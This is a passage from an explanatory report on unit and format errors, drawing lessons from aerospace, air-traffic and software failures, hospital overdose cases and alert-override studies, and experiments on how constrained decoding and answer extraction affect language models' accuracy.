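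The Board of Inquiry's *Recommendations* (1985) describe an inherent danger in a fleet that mixes metric and imperial aircraft. Having one standard unit mattered more than whether the airline chose metric or imperial. Converting each 767 back to imperial readings would have cost US$65,000.

### The Discovery laser test (1985)

In June 1985 the US Air Force tried to track the space shuttle Discovery with a low-power laser from the top of Haleakala, a volcano on Maui. A mirror in one of the shuttle's windows was meant to reflect the beam back to the ground. The crew entered the figures that Mission Control had given them, and the guidance system accepted them. Discovery then rolled the wrong way and passed over Maui with the window facing away from the ground. The figures were in feet, but the guidance system expected nautical miles, according to the NASA statement in the Los Angeles Times'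 *An Upside Down 'Star Wars' Test of Shuttle Fails* (1985).

The newspaper calls these figures "attitude change information." Attitude is measured in angles, not feet, so the figure that caused the error was presumably the height of the laser station, about 10,000 feet. A station 10,000 nautical miles up would be far above a shuttle orbiting at about 200 miles, so a window turned toward it would face away from the Earth.

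A simple cap would have caught this error, because the error made the number larger. Mount Everest is less than 5 nautical miles high, so the guidance system could have rejected any ground station listed above 5 nautical miles. That rule would have rejected this station. It would also have rejected any other station more than 5 feet above sea level if someone had entered its height in feet.

The mistake had only minor consequences. The crew repeated the test that Friday, and the laser tracked the shuttle for about two and a half minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shuttle Offers Dazzling Light Show With Music in Successful Test*.

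### Ariane 5 (1996): a loud failure that turned silent

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on June 4, 1996. The unit that measured its orientation and movement used practically the same software as the unit on the older Ariane 4. This software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. The number never got that high on Ariane 4, but it exceeded the limit on Ariane 5, which built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

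The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reports that engineers identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including this one, because they believed from Ariane 4 that each was physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it.

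When the conversion failed, the software shut down the unit's computer, as its specification required. The rocket's backup unit, which had identical hardware and software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. An identical backup protects against a broken part, but not against a wrong assumption that both units share.

Up to this point the failure was loud, but the failed unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart. A safeguard that returns an error code to a program expecting a dose could fail in the same way.

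Shutting down the processor was clearly wrong. The calculation that failed had no use after lift-off, but a rocket in flight needs guidance. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wrote, "It was the decision to cease the processor operation which finally proved fatal." The engineers had designed the shutdown for random hardware faults, where handing over to a backup makes sense.

The board recommended that no sensor should be allowed to stop sending its best available data. That is good advice for a rocket, but it is risky for a dose check because the receiving program could mistake a best guess for an ordinary measurement, and the error could go unnoticed. The data should therefore carry a warning that the program can recognize.

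### UK air traffic control (2023): one flight plan stops them all

On August 28, 2023, the system that processes flight plans for the UK's air traffic controllers stopped because of a single flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The airline's plan complied with the international rules, but it contained a name that referred to two places.

The software had to work out where the flight would leave UK airspace, so it searched for a waypoint (a named point on the route) near the exit that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates because Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, had added them later. Then it found DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the flight seemed to leave UK airspace long before entering it.

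The software treated this as impossible, raised an error and disconnected itself to keep bad data from the controllers. The backup then took over, received the same plan and did the same thing. The sequence took about 20 seconds, according to the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written for the Civil Aviation Authority, the UK's aviation regulator.

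Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, but the system normally handled 700 to 800 in a busy hour. The queue released a plan only after the system had processed it, so the faulty plan stayed at the front. Each time engineers reconnected the system, it received the same plan and stopped again. They waited more than four hours before calling the manufacturer, which estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes.

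The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million in total. The panel found no reports of safety incidents resulting directly from it.

The operator, NERL, defended the shutdown on the grounds that the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many, and that the error stopped it from finishing the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue. The manufacturer added that the system must not lose messages, since later ones may amend earlier ones. The CAA's panel still thought the designers should have found a better way to handle such a plan, for example by quarantining it.

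The panel's argument is stronger. The software had misread the plan, so it was right to reject it. But the case for failing closed depends on how much disruption stopping causes, and setting aside one plan for a person to examine causes almost none compared with stopping every plan in the country. The system could still have shut down if several plans in a row had failed. NERL's point about the queue describes a limitation of the design and doesn't justify it. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have kept the backup from receiving a plan that had just stopped the primary system.

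The check on the order of the waypoints worked well, since without it the software would have silently passed on a misread route. The check caught the error only because the wrong DVL came before the UK on the route. A misread name that left the order plausible would presumably have gone through. NERL's design document required the software to handle duplicate names, but the manufacturer missed that logic in the code, and neither company found the omission in testing.

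### CrowdStrike (2024): a stop that nobody designed

CrowdStrike's security software runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The software compares activity on the computer with patterns that the company sends out in frequent updates. On July 19, 2024, one of these updates crashed Windows computers that received it.

The cause was a disagreement about a count. In February 2024 the company had introduced a new type of pattern. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20 values, as CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains. (Which side was wrong depends on where one starts. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) puts it the other way round, with a sensor that expected 20 fields and an update that provided 21.)

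For five months the mismatch had no effect. Every pattern had a wildcard, which matches any value, in field 21, so the software never read the missing value. The company's tests used a wildcard there as well. The July update was the first to contain a condition other than a wildcard in that field. A program called the Content Validator passed the update before release because it was also built for 21 inputs. On customers' computers, the software tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list in memory, and crashed Windows.

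The validator had the same weakness as the fuel checks in Montreal and Ottawa. It compared the update with a definition that was wrong. To catch the error, it would have had to count the values the code actually supplied.

The software stopped because it had no check on the length of the list, not because anyone had chosen that response. Ten days later, about 99% of the company's Windows sensors were back online. CrowdStrike has since added a length check, a build-time comparison of the two counts, tests with a real condition in every field, and staged releases. With the length check, a bad pattern should disable one detection rule instead of the customer's whole computer. That is a much better way for a security product to fail, provided somebody finds out that the rule isn't working.

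### What the accidents leave out

Investigators are very good at establishing how an accident happened. The Ariane board recovered both inertial reference units and reproduced the failure in simulation, leaving little doubt about the cause. Investigations are less useful for estimating how often unit errors occur, because hardly anyone convenes a board of inquiry for one that did no harm.

The orbiter itself could easily have been such a case. It came in about 170 km too low after firing its thrusters 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. If the error grew roughly in proportion to the number of firings, the expected number would have brought it in only 12 to 17 km too low. It would then have passed more than 200 km above Mars, well above the 80 km limit, and quite possibly nobody would have discovered that the file was wrong.

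A failure rate can mislead even when the total number of cases is known. NERL reported that its system had successfully processed over 15 million flight plans before the one that stopped it, so this kind of shutdown was very rare. That figure doesn't show how often the software misread a waypoint but still produced a plausible route, because such a plan would have counted as a success.

Similar caution applies to the organizational causes. NASA's second report attributes most mission failures and serious errors to breakdowns in communication or failures to follow existing processes. This may well be true, but successful missions also have overworked staff and unanswered e-mails. The board considered seven other failure investigations and some successful missions, which is a small sample for estimating how much each problem raises the risk.

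Records of errors found in testing are less selective, since they include errors that never caused an accident. In 1993 the computer scientist Robyn Lutz published a study of software errors that engineers found while testing NASA's Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Lutz concluded that the safety-related errors arose most often from gaps between the documented requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about the software's interface with the rest of the system. This is good evidence that interface errors are an ordinary part of complex engineering. But such a study cannot show how likely a particular interface is to be wrong, and it omits errors that the tests missed. It would have omitted the error in the orbiter's thruster file, which nobody found until after the spacecraft was lost.

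## Medication dosing errors: case reports and hospital records

Hospitals have used rule-based dose checks for many years. Their software logs cover millions of prescriptions, most of which harmed nobody, so they show better than accident reports how often a check fires and how people respond. Hospitals also produce detailed accounts of single overdoses. In the cases below, people rather than language models wrote the doses, but the person or program that read them assumed a unit, time period or number format that the writer had not meant.

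### A 39-fold overdose in San Francisco

In 2013 a nurse at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ antibiotic tablets at once instead of one. Robert Wachter, who ran hospital medicine at UCSF, built *The Digital Doctor*, his 2015 book about computers in medicine, around the case. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), Wachter says the hospital had the best system money could buy, so the same error could happen anywhere.

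The boy took Septra, a common antibiotic, because a rare genetic disease gave him constant infections. In Wachter's account of the order, reprinted on the blog Isegoria, everyone involved wanted the boy to have one 160 mg tablet twice a day. But the hospital required weight-based orders for children under 40 kg, and he weighed 38.6 kg, so the doctor ordered 5 mg per kilogram, which the software converted to 193 mg. A 160 mg tablet is 17% less than that, and another rule barred the pharmacist from approving a difference of more than 5%. The pharmacist therefore texted the doctor that the correct dose was 160 mg and asked for a new order.

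The doctor reopened the order, typed "160" and clicked "Accept." The hospital had set the dose box to default to milligrams per kilogram for children under 40 kg, so the order was now for 160 mg/kg, or 6,176 mg. The pharmacist's message had included the right unit, but the doctor typed only the number.

Mistaking milligrams for milligrams per kilogram multiplies the dose by the patient's weight in kilograms. This boy's error was close to the largest possible, since the default applied only below 40 kg. In a 3 kg newborn the same mistake would triple the dose, and a limit wide enough for ordinary prescribing might well allow that.

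A 39-fold overdose is much easier to catch, and the hospital's software caught it. The doctor and the pharmacist each saw an overdose alert on screen and clicked past it, as Wachter explains in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* At the time, UCSF's doctors were getting about 30,000 alerts a month and its pharmacists 160,000. EyeWorld (2017), a magazine for eye surgeons, quotes Wachter as saying that the doctor, with dozens of tasks outstanding and other sick children waiting, took this for one more alert that didn't matter. Colleagues had also advised the doctor to ignore the alerts, according to the primer *Alert Fatigue*.

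The order then went to a $7 million robot that packs pills for the wards. In a passage quoted on Rough Type, the technology writer Nicholas Carr's blog, the pharmacist in the case told Wachter that the hospital had stopped having pharmacists check the robot's work because the robot was so accurate. The robot packed exactly the 38½ tablets ordered.

The nurse thought the dose was strange. In Perna (2015), *An Exclusive Interview with Robert Wachter, Author of Digital Doctor*, Wachter says that the nurse was working on an unfamiliar floor and reasoned that the order must have passed some strong checks to get that far. The nurse then scanned the barcode, and the scanner confirmed the order because the packet matched it. The scan only compared the packet with the order, so it could not detect an error in the order itself. CrowdStrike's validator had the same weakness.

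| Check | What it compared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5% rounding rule | calculated dose with tablet size | loud: stopped a harmless order |
| Alert to the doctor | dose with a maximum | loud: the doctor dismissed it |
| Alert to the pharmacist | dose with a maximum | loud: the pharmacist dismissed it |
| Packing robot | nothing that bears on the size of the dose | silent |
| Barcode scan | packet with order | silent: confirmed the wrong order |

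The boy complained of tingling and numbness that night. Six hours after he took the pills, a doctor looking for the cause saw the dose in the record. The poison control center had never heard of such a large overdose of this antibiotic. The boy had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

The rule in this case had the unit, compared the correct quantity with the correct limit, and flagged the order, unlike the rule in the levothyroxine example, which compared the wrong quantity and approved an overdose. It failed because the limit was soft and two tired people could override it. A hard limit at, say, ten times the usual dose would have stopped the order however many alerts the doctor had seen that day.

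The 5% rule deserves more blame than it usually gets. Without it, the pharmacist could have approved the first order and the boy would have taken one tablet. The rule stopped a harmless order over a difference of 33 mg, so a busy person had to enter the dose again, in a box set to the wrong unit. Failing closed can cause more than a delay, because the retry can introduce a worse error. A safeguard that rejects a language model's answer and asks for another carries the same risk.

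Wachter notes that the designers could have left the unit blank to make doctors choose one every time, but that few systems do this because it adds so many clicks. In Salber's (2015) review of the book, *Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine's computer age*, the software defaults to the unit the doctor last used, not to one set by the patient's weight. Both versions produce the same overdose in this case, since the first order was in mg/kg. They would produce different errors elsewhere, so a tester working from the wrong version would look for errors in the wrong patients. Wachter is the better source because he investigated the case first-hand.

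Carr argues that a pharmacist or technician would almost certainly have noticed the problem that the robot missed. Counting out 38½ tablets by hand would make most people hesitate. But the nurse also had doubts about the tablets, and she gave them anyway because the earlier checks made the dose seem correct. A technician filling an order that a doctor had signed and a pharmacist had approved might also have gone ahead despite doubts.

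### Day or dose, milligrams or micrograms

*Medication Overdose* (Kaushal, 2003) describes a 15-year-old boy with AIDS who was having continuous seizures. A doctor ordered a maintenance dose of phenytoin, an anti-seizure drug, in "mg/kg/d" and did not specify whether "d" meant day or dose. The boy received about three times the intended amount. His blood level reached 98, far above the therapeutic range of 10 to 20. A pharmacist spotted the problem later that day, and the boy recovered.

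A similar ambiguity led to the death of Betsy Lehman, a health columnist at the Boston Globe, in 1994. The order for a chemotherapy drug read 4 grams per square meter of body surface "over four days." The doctor meant 1 gram per square meter each day, but Lehman received 4 each day and died of heart damage three weeks later. Another breast cancer patient received an identical overdose around the same time and survived.

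In both orders the number and the unit of mass were correct, but the error was in the basis, as with the two 2,000 mg doses of paracetamol that GPT-4o-mini approved. A safeguard cannot determine from "4 grams" alone whether the patient will get 4 grams or 16.

Kaushal proposed computerized ordering, which prevents ambiguous orders by putting every order into a complete, standard format. This would have helped both patients. Ten years later, though, the Septra order at UCSF was complete, standard and unambiguous, but wrong. In the terms used for language models, it was valid under the schema but contained an incorrect value. A required unit field spares the reader from guessing the unit. But if the software fills in that field by default, the unit is still a guess, made at an earlier step, and it looks like the doctor's choice.

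The 2006 zinc case is the plainest confusion of units in this group. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit that collects reports of medication errors, described it in its newsletter the following year. A pharmacist was entering a premature baby's intravenous nutrition order into the software that controls an automated mixing machine, and gave the zinc in milligrams instead of micrograms. The machine mixed a solution with 1,000 times the prescribed zinc, and the baby died. Premature babies' zinc needs don't vary nearly that much, so even a very loose hard limit would have blocked the entry. Such a limit could have used the unit because the pharmacist had entered it, whereas the levothyroxine cap treated "1 mg" as 1.

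Converting a dose to the right unit does not help if the dose is already wrong. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011), a case study from the insurer of Harvard's hospitals, describes a woman who took the heart drug digoxin. Her list of home medications gave the dose as "0.0625" with no unit, and nobody checked it. By the time she reached a rehabilitation facility, the dose had increased tenfold. The facility's software did not accept milligrams, so the admitting doctor correctly converted the dose to micrograms, but the resulting order was for 625 micrograms instead of about 62.

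Accepting only one unit is a sensible design, and the system worked as intended here, but requiring someone to convert the dose did not ensure that anyone checked where the number came from. As in San Francisco, the software then warned the pharmacist that the dose was above the daily maximum. The pharmacist overrode the warning without making the call to the doctor that hospital policy required. A nurse copied 625 micrograms into the administration record, and the woman received ten times the intended dose and died.

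### Lost decimal points and switched meters

Kaushal advised prescribers to write "0.5 mg" and never ".5 mg," since a reader can easily miss a decimal point with nothing in front of it. Twenty years later, in 2023, the Android app for controlling the Omnipod 5 insulin pump ignored the decimal point if a user entered a dose of less than one unit without the leading zero. FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error* reports that ".2" became 2 units and ".20" could become 20. The recall covered 28,919 devices in the United States, and FDA put it in its most serious category.

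The app displayed the misread dose on both the calculator and a confirmation screen. The last safeguard was therefore the user, who had to notice a missing decimal point in a number they had just typed and expected to see. A fixed limit might catch 20 units but would be unlikely to catch 2, which is an ordinary dose for many people with diabetes. Some users need a fraction of a unit at a time and others need more than ten, so a range based on the user's own recent doses would work much better than one range for everybody.

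Insulet, the manufacturer, released a corrected version in December 2023 and made the old one unusable two weeks later. A closely related fault then appeared in the iPhone app, which did not recognize the decimal comma that many countries use instead of a point. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025), someone who changed the phone's region or number format could enter 0.1 units and have the app read it as 1. The app was available only in the United States, and its designers presumably assumed American number formats. People had downloaded the app 122,823 times, and about 80,000 were still using it.

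In both faults the unit label was correct throughout. The interface specification failed because it did not define which characters count as part of a number, a detail that is usually left out.

On glucose meters, the unit itself can accidentally switch between mg/dL and mmol/L. The Vindicator's *FDA issues warning on glucose meters* reports that 2.25 million people used the Abbott meters affected by a 2005 warning. Abbott did not recall them, but it locked new meters to the correct unit at the factory. A lock is a better remedy than a warning because it prevents the meter from showing the wrong unit, so the user doesn't have to notice the error. However, it protects only the meters that have it, and nearly twenty years later some Roche meters could still show the wrong unit.

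### How prescribers respond to alerts

The largest study of overdose orders is *Analysis of Electronic Medication Orders with Large Overdoses*, which Kirkendall, Kouril and colleagues published in Applied Clinical Informatics in 2014. They collected all 5.4 million medication orders that staff at a US children's hospital placed between June 2011 and May 2013, along with 2.2 million dosing alerts. They then re-entered orders in a test copy of the software to see why each alert had appeared. They looked especially at orders for more than five times the recommended dose, and at extreme ones for more than a hundred times.

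About 8% of orders produced an alert that the prescriber could see, and roughly a quarter of those alerts concerned overdoses, which works out to roughly 100,000 visible overdose alerts in two years. Prescribers took corrective action after only 4% to 10% of them. Trainees responded more often than senior prescribers, and the response rate fell as the size of the overdose increased.

Prescribers probably dismissed these alerts mainly because many of the overdoses existed only in the software. Hardly anyone means to order a hundred times the normal dose, and an order that large would usually be impossible to carry out. But if a doctor orders in micrograms and the dosing table is in milligrams, a correct order looks like a thousandfold overdose. The prescriber sees that the order is fine, dismisses the alert, and learns that the most extreme alerts are the least credible. Kirkendall and colleagues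 traced the extreme overdoses to eight causes and identified a change in the system's design that would reduce each one, as one would expect if the fault lay mostly in the interface. Interface errors therefore produce false alarms and also teach people to dismiss real ones. The alert for a 39-fold overdose like the one in San Francisco would have appeared among those false alarms.

High override rates are also common in other hospitals and for other kinds of alert. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found in 2022 that staff in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. The software produced 323 alerts for every 100 medications ordered for inpatients. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, from January 2026, still puts the upper end of override rates above 90%.

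An override rate doesn't show how many overrides were mistakes. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, cites a large medical center where each admission produced an average of 48 alerts, 92% of which were later judged clinically insignificant. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have been right 92% of the time but missed about four significant alerts per admission. The center withdrew the system and brought back a version with 75% fewer alerts. If the redesign removed only insignificant alerts, about a third of those remaining would have been clinically significant.

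The reasons staff record for overrides don't help much in telling good overrides from bad ones. In the Saudi hospitals, 37.7% of overrides had no recorded reason. An eye doctor told EyeWorld about an alert that requires a justification before it will close, and about entering "Benefit outweighs risk" every time. A researcher who later counted those entries could mistake a routine response for careful judgment.

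Narrower alerts can do far better. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined an alert for patients whose genes make them slow to clear common painkillers such as ibuprofen. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. Of those overrides, 845 involved patients who already had a painkiller of this type on record. Among the other patients, clinicians overrode only 37 of 949 alerts, about 4%. These clinicians were evidently reading the alert and deciding whether to follow it, though whether earlier use justifies an override is a medical question.

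It is less clear that simply cutting the number of alerts would help. Wachter thinks each useless alert makes people less likely to read the next, so hospitals should review their alerts one by one and remove those that everyone dismisses. But Dexheimer, Kirkendall and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of medication alerts on prescriber response in a pediatric hospital*, found that seeing more alerts in a day did not directly make prescribers less responsive. They concluded that efforts aimed only at the number of alerts were unlikely to work. Prescribers responded best at 2 a.m. and on Wednesdays, which suggests that much besides the alert itself affects the response. The two positions are closer than they look, because a count over one day is weak evidence about a habit formed over months, and removing alerts that are nearly always wrong, as Wachter proposes, would improve the average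 alert as well as reduce the number.

How well a safeguard's warning works depends on the recipient's experience with earlier warnings. A dose cap that sends a language model's doubtful outputs to a clinician will work well in a short trial, when every alert is new. If most of the alerts turn out to come from mismatched units, the cap may work very badly a year later.

### Tenfold errors and the cases nobody reports

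A misplaced decimal point or a mix-up of units often changes a dose by a factor of ten, and errors that large are noticeable enough to count. From July 2017 to June 2019, pediatricians and hospital pharmacists in Wales reported every such error they knew of in children under 16, for a total of 50. The count covered doses that were a tenth or less of the intended amount, as well as errors that someone caught in time. Yincent Tse, a kidney specialist who worked on the study, stressed how varied the cases were in an interview for *Fatal mistakes* in The Pharmaceutical Journal. They involved 37 different medicines, so no short list of dangerous drugs would have covered them. Faulty calculations, including unit mix-ups, were a major cause.

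Of the 50 errors, 31 involved medicines given by mouth or by tube. In that group, the errors that reached a child all involved liquids. Kaushal suggests this is because children's liquid doses are so small that ten times the right volume may still not look suspicious. Ten tablets in place of one usually look suspicious, so the 38½ tablets in the San Francisco case are a rare exception. An insulin pump or a machine that mixes nutrition gives people even less to see than a syringe does.

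Electronic prescribing does not prevent these errors. The newsletter Patient Safety Solutions describes a British investigation, published in 2021, into the case of a child who received ten times the intended dose of dalteparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. A junior doctor had prescribed the drug in the hospital's electronic system, and the child received the wrong dose five times in three days.

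Fifty cases in two years is a small number for a country of three million people, but the true number is surely higher, because the count leaves out errors that nobody noticed or reported. The FDA's figure of two injuries from the Omnipod fault leaves them out too. Someone whose blood sugar dropped after a dose of 2 units might well have blamed lunch or exercise, and someone who spotted the wrong number on the confirmation screen had no injury to report.

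Some kinds of incident are also more likely to be reported than others. In *Medication errors and error chains involving high-alert medications*, Kuitunen, Saksa and Holmström (2025) studied incidents self-reported by staff at a children's hospital and found that a quarter involved more than one error, with a maximum of four. That may be how such incidents usually happen, or chains of errors may be more likely to do visible harm or seem more worth reporting. The San Francisco case became public in such detail only because the hospital, the boy's mother and the staff involved all agreed to it. Wachter told Perna that permission would probably have been impossible to get if the boy had died.

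Case reports therefore have the same limits as accident investigations. Hospital logs do not depend on anyone's willingness to report, but an alert log contains only what the rule detected. When a dose in the wrong unit or on the wrong basis is below the maximum, the software raises no alert and stores the order as an ordinary prescription. In a log of 5.4 million orders, a newborn's tripled dose could look like a correct dose for a larger baby.

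## Experiments on language models: valid format, wrong unit or value

Researchers testing a language model can count the wrong answers that no rule would have caught, which a hospital's alert log cannot show, because they already know the right answer to each question. Most of the experiments below used small models or models that newer ones have since surpassed, so each result includes the model's name and, where the developer has published it, its size in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

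### How constrained decoding works

At each step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary and normally picks one with a high score. Before that choice, constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break the format. The software identifies these tokens by converting the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what can come next in the output, and checking it after each token.

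Suppose a schema requires the field "dose_mcg" to hold a number, and the model is about to write the string "0.1 mg", starting with a quotation mark. A number cannot start with a quotation mark, so the filter blocks that token and the model has to start with a digit. It may convert the dose to micrograms and write 100, or drop the unit and write 0.1. The filter accepts both because both are numbers. If the model writes 0.1, the filter has also removed the only sign of the error, since "0.1 mg" in a text field would have shown the unit.

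### Valid output with the wrong contents

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or writing a function call (a structured request for another program to do something). Without constraints, the models produced valid output on 11 to 14 of the tasks. With either of two constrained-decoding programs, all five produced valid output every time. The contents also improved. Llama 3.2 1B rose from 77.1% to 98.6% correct with the better program, but it and two other models stayed below 100%.

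Some of this improvement came from a change of data type. On the receipt task, two models scored zero because they wrote prices as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks or "$4.98". They had evidently read the prices correctly, and they got full marks once the constraint made them write the number 4.98. Losing the dollar sign hardly matters on a receipt from a known country, but a numeric field would also remove other unit labels, such as "mg".

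The constraint could not supply what a model left out. One task called for a web search and an email. Qwen3 0.6B called only the search, with or without the constraint. Its output was still valid because the schema required just one call. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls under one of the programs and got full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

That email got full marks because Chavan's scoring of function calls checks whether the required arguments are present, not whether they are correct. For extracted values, the scorer ignores punctuation, including periods, so "TechCorp Inc." matches "TechCorp Inc". This is reasonable for names, but if the scorer also ignores periods in numbers, it treats ".2" and "2" as the same answer, which is the error the Omnipod app made with insulin doses. The accuracy figures may therefore be somewhat too high.

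Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, also checked the arguments, running three models on part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. Two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, already wrote valid calls every time. Enforcing the schema left their accuracy unchanged at 55.5% and 54.5%, so nearly half of their valid calls were wrong.

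Qwen3-8B had more to gain, since only 84.5% of its calls were valid without the constraint. Enforcing the schema raised that to 100% but raised accuracy only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Verma thinks the model had already got the extra correct calls right but written them in a broken format. If the constraint left the other calls alone, about one call in ten changed from a malformed call, which a parser would have reported, to a valid but wrong call, which it would not.

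Verma also tested whether the models refrained from calling a function when none of those available suited the request. Mistral 7B made a call anyway in 54% of these cases, compared with 8.5% for Qwen3-8B. A fourth model wrote its calls in a format the parser could not read. The parser counted these calls as restraint, so the model appeared to hold back 97.5% of the time, more than any other. This interface error would have misled anyone choosing a cautious model by that score alone, but Verma noticed it and left the model out of the comparison.

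### When the constraint changes the answer

Constrained decoding can also make a model write a worse value than it would have written freely. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 200 requests to schedule a meeting, and the model had to return the date, start time, duration in minutes and other details as JSON. Every output was valid whether the prompt merely asked for this format or constrained decoding enforced it, but the share of correct outputs fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when the format was enforced. In one case, a request for a 30-minute meeting with Leo produced a duration of 180. Neither a calendar nor any sensible cap on meeting length would reject a three-hour meeting.

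Ray suggests that a small model has little capacity to spare, so following a rigid format leaves less for the task. This fits Ray's results on two-step arithmetic, where three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters gave the right answer 32.2% of the time when asked for JSON and 5.3% when forced to produce it. A model that is only asked for JSON can depart from the format and write out its working first. But the explanation doesn't fit the calendar test, where the model only had to copy the number 30 from the request. Of the 104 failures, 102 had a wrong duration and no other error, which looks more like a quirk of one model, one schema and one decoding program than a general lack of capacity. When Ray repeated a simpler test with a second decoding program, the accuracy of one of the three models depended on which program ran it.

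Other tests found anything from a large loss to a large gain:

| Study | Model | Task | Correct without enforcement | Correct with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray | Qwen2.5-1.5B | calendar requests | 91.5% | 48.0% |
| Ray | Qwen2.5-3B | short reasoning problems | 39.0% | 23.7% |
| Verma | Llama 3.1 8B | school mathematics | 80.5% | 55.2% |
| Verma | Qwen3-8B | school mathematics | 95.1% | 93.9% |
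| Verma | Llama 3.1 8B | function calls | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Chavan | Llama 3.2 1B | 14 structured tasks | 77.1% | 98.6% |

Llama 3.1 8B lost 25 points on mathematics and none on function calls, so the loss depends on the task as well as the model. Constraints seem to help most where a model often breaks the format and the content is easy, as in many of Chavan's tasks. They do the most harm where the model needs room to reason. Ray also let four small models solve each problem freely, then packaged the answer as JSON. With this method, every output was valid and 40.7% were correct, compared with 26.8% correct for a direct schema. The trial had only 20 examples of each kind of problem, and the packaging step can itself extract the wrong number.

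The evidence from larger models is harder to interpret. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on extracting data from 35 PDF documents. With the schema in the prompt, 107 of the 210 outputs were valid. In 31 of the failures, the only fault was a stray comma, an error that constrained decoding prevents. Yet with the providers' own constrained modes, the number of valid outputs fell to 77, mainly because all three providers rejected the résumé schema as too complex or unsupported. The same schema had worked in 26 of 42 attempts when it was part of the prompt. Because the rejection is explicit, a developer would notice it early.

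Ferguson and colleagues also report that GPT-5's accuracy on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0% in constrained mode, and suggest that following the grammar may reduce the model's attention to the document. However, their scoring gives a failed extraction zero for every field. With ten credit agreements in the test, two failed extractions would cause about the same drop without any additional wrong values. GPT-5.2's accuracy on research papers rose from 6.2% to 51.0%. These results are good evidence that constrained modes can reject complicated schemas, but weak evidence that they make large models write wrong values.

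### How much depends on the extractor

Sarkar's paper on the insulin controller did not report how often its decoder *D* picked the wrong number out of the model's text. Verma measured something close to this on school mathematics. Verma had Qwen3-8B answer 1,319 problems once each and scored the saved replies with three extractors. Taking the last number gave 90.4% correct, taking the number after an agreed marker gave 87.9%, and a looser search for typical phrases gave 54.6%. The best and worst extractors must therefore have taken different numbers from at least about 36% of the replies. This effect is larger than any Verma found from constrained decoding.

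Taking the last number in a reply as the answer works well for mathematics because a solution usually ends with its answer, but a reply about a dose may end with the time of the next blood test. If a length limit cuts a reply off, an extractor will usually still find a last number, but it will come from the middle of the working. When Verma limited replies to 256 tokens, 59% of them were incomplete and accuracy was 51.6%, compared with 93.2% at 1,024 tokens.

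### Missing units and failed conversions

Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, tested 17 models, ranging from open models with 4 billion parameters to GPT-5, on 1,624 questions about patients' vital signs. They presented the same measurements as structured data, in one fixed sentence pattern, and in wording from real clinical notes. GPT-5 found single values almost perfectly in every format (100% correct on structured data and 98.75% on notes), but its accuracy in counting the readings that met a condition fell from 78.6% on structured data to 62.2% on notes.

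The notes were also longer, which could explain part of the fall. The team therefore changed one feature of the fixed sentences at a time. Abbreviating vital sign names and leaving out units caused most of the additional errors, especially in combination, while changing the punctuation made hardly any difference. They think the models use these cues to match each number to its measurement. That is plausible, because a bare 98 could be a heart rate, an oxygen saturation or a temperature in Fahrenheit. A missing unit can therefore lead a model to confuse two quantities as well as two scales.

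This benchmark does not show how often models write the wrong unit themselves. Its scorer takes the number from the reply and discards any unit, so a model that answered "37 °F" for a temperature of 37 °C would get full marks.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, did count unit errors separately. They gave models 940 medical calculations, such as estimating kidney function from a patient's notes, and used another language model to classify the mistakes. A unit conversion error meant that the model failed to convert a value or used the wrong factor, for example by treating 134 micromoles per liter of creatinine as 134 mg/dL. For Llama 3.1 8B the counts were:

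| Help given to the model | Unit conversion errors | Arithmetic errors |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond step-by-step reasoning | 204 | 426 |
| Running its calculation as Python code | 181 | 91 |
| Looking up the correct formula | 107 | 318 |
| Both | 83 | 74 |

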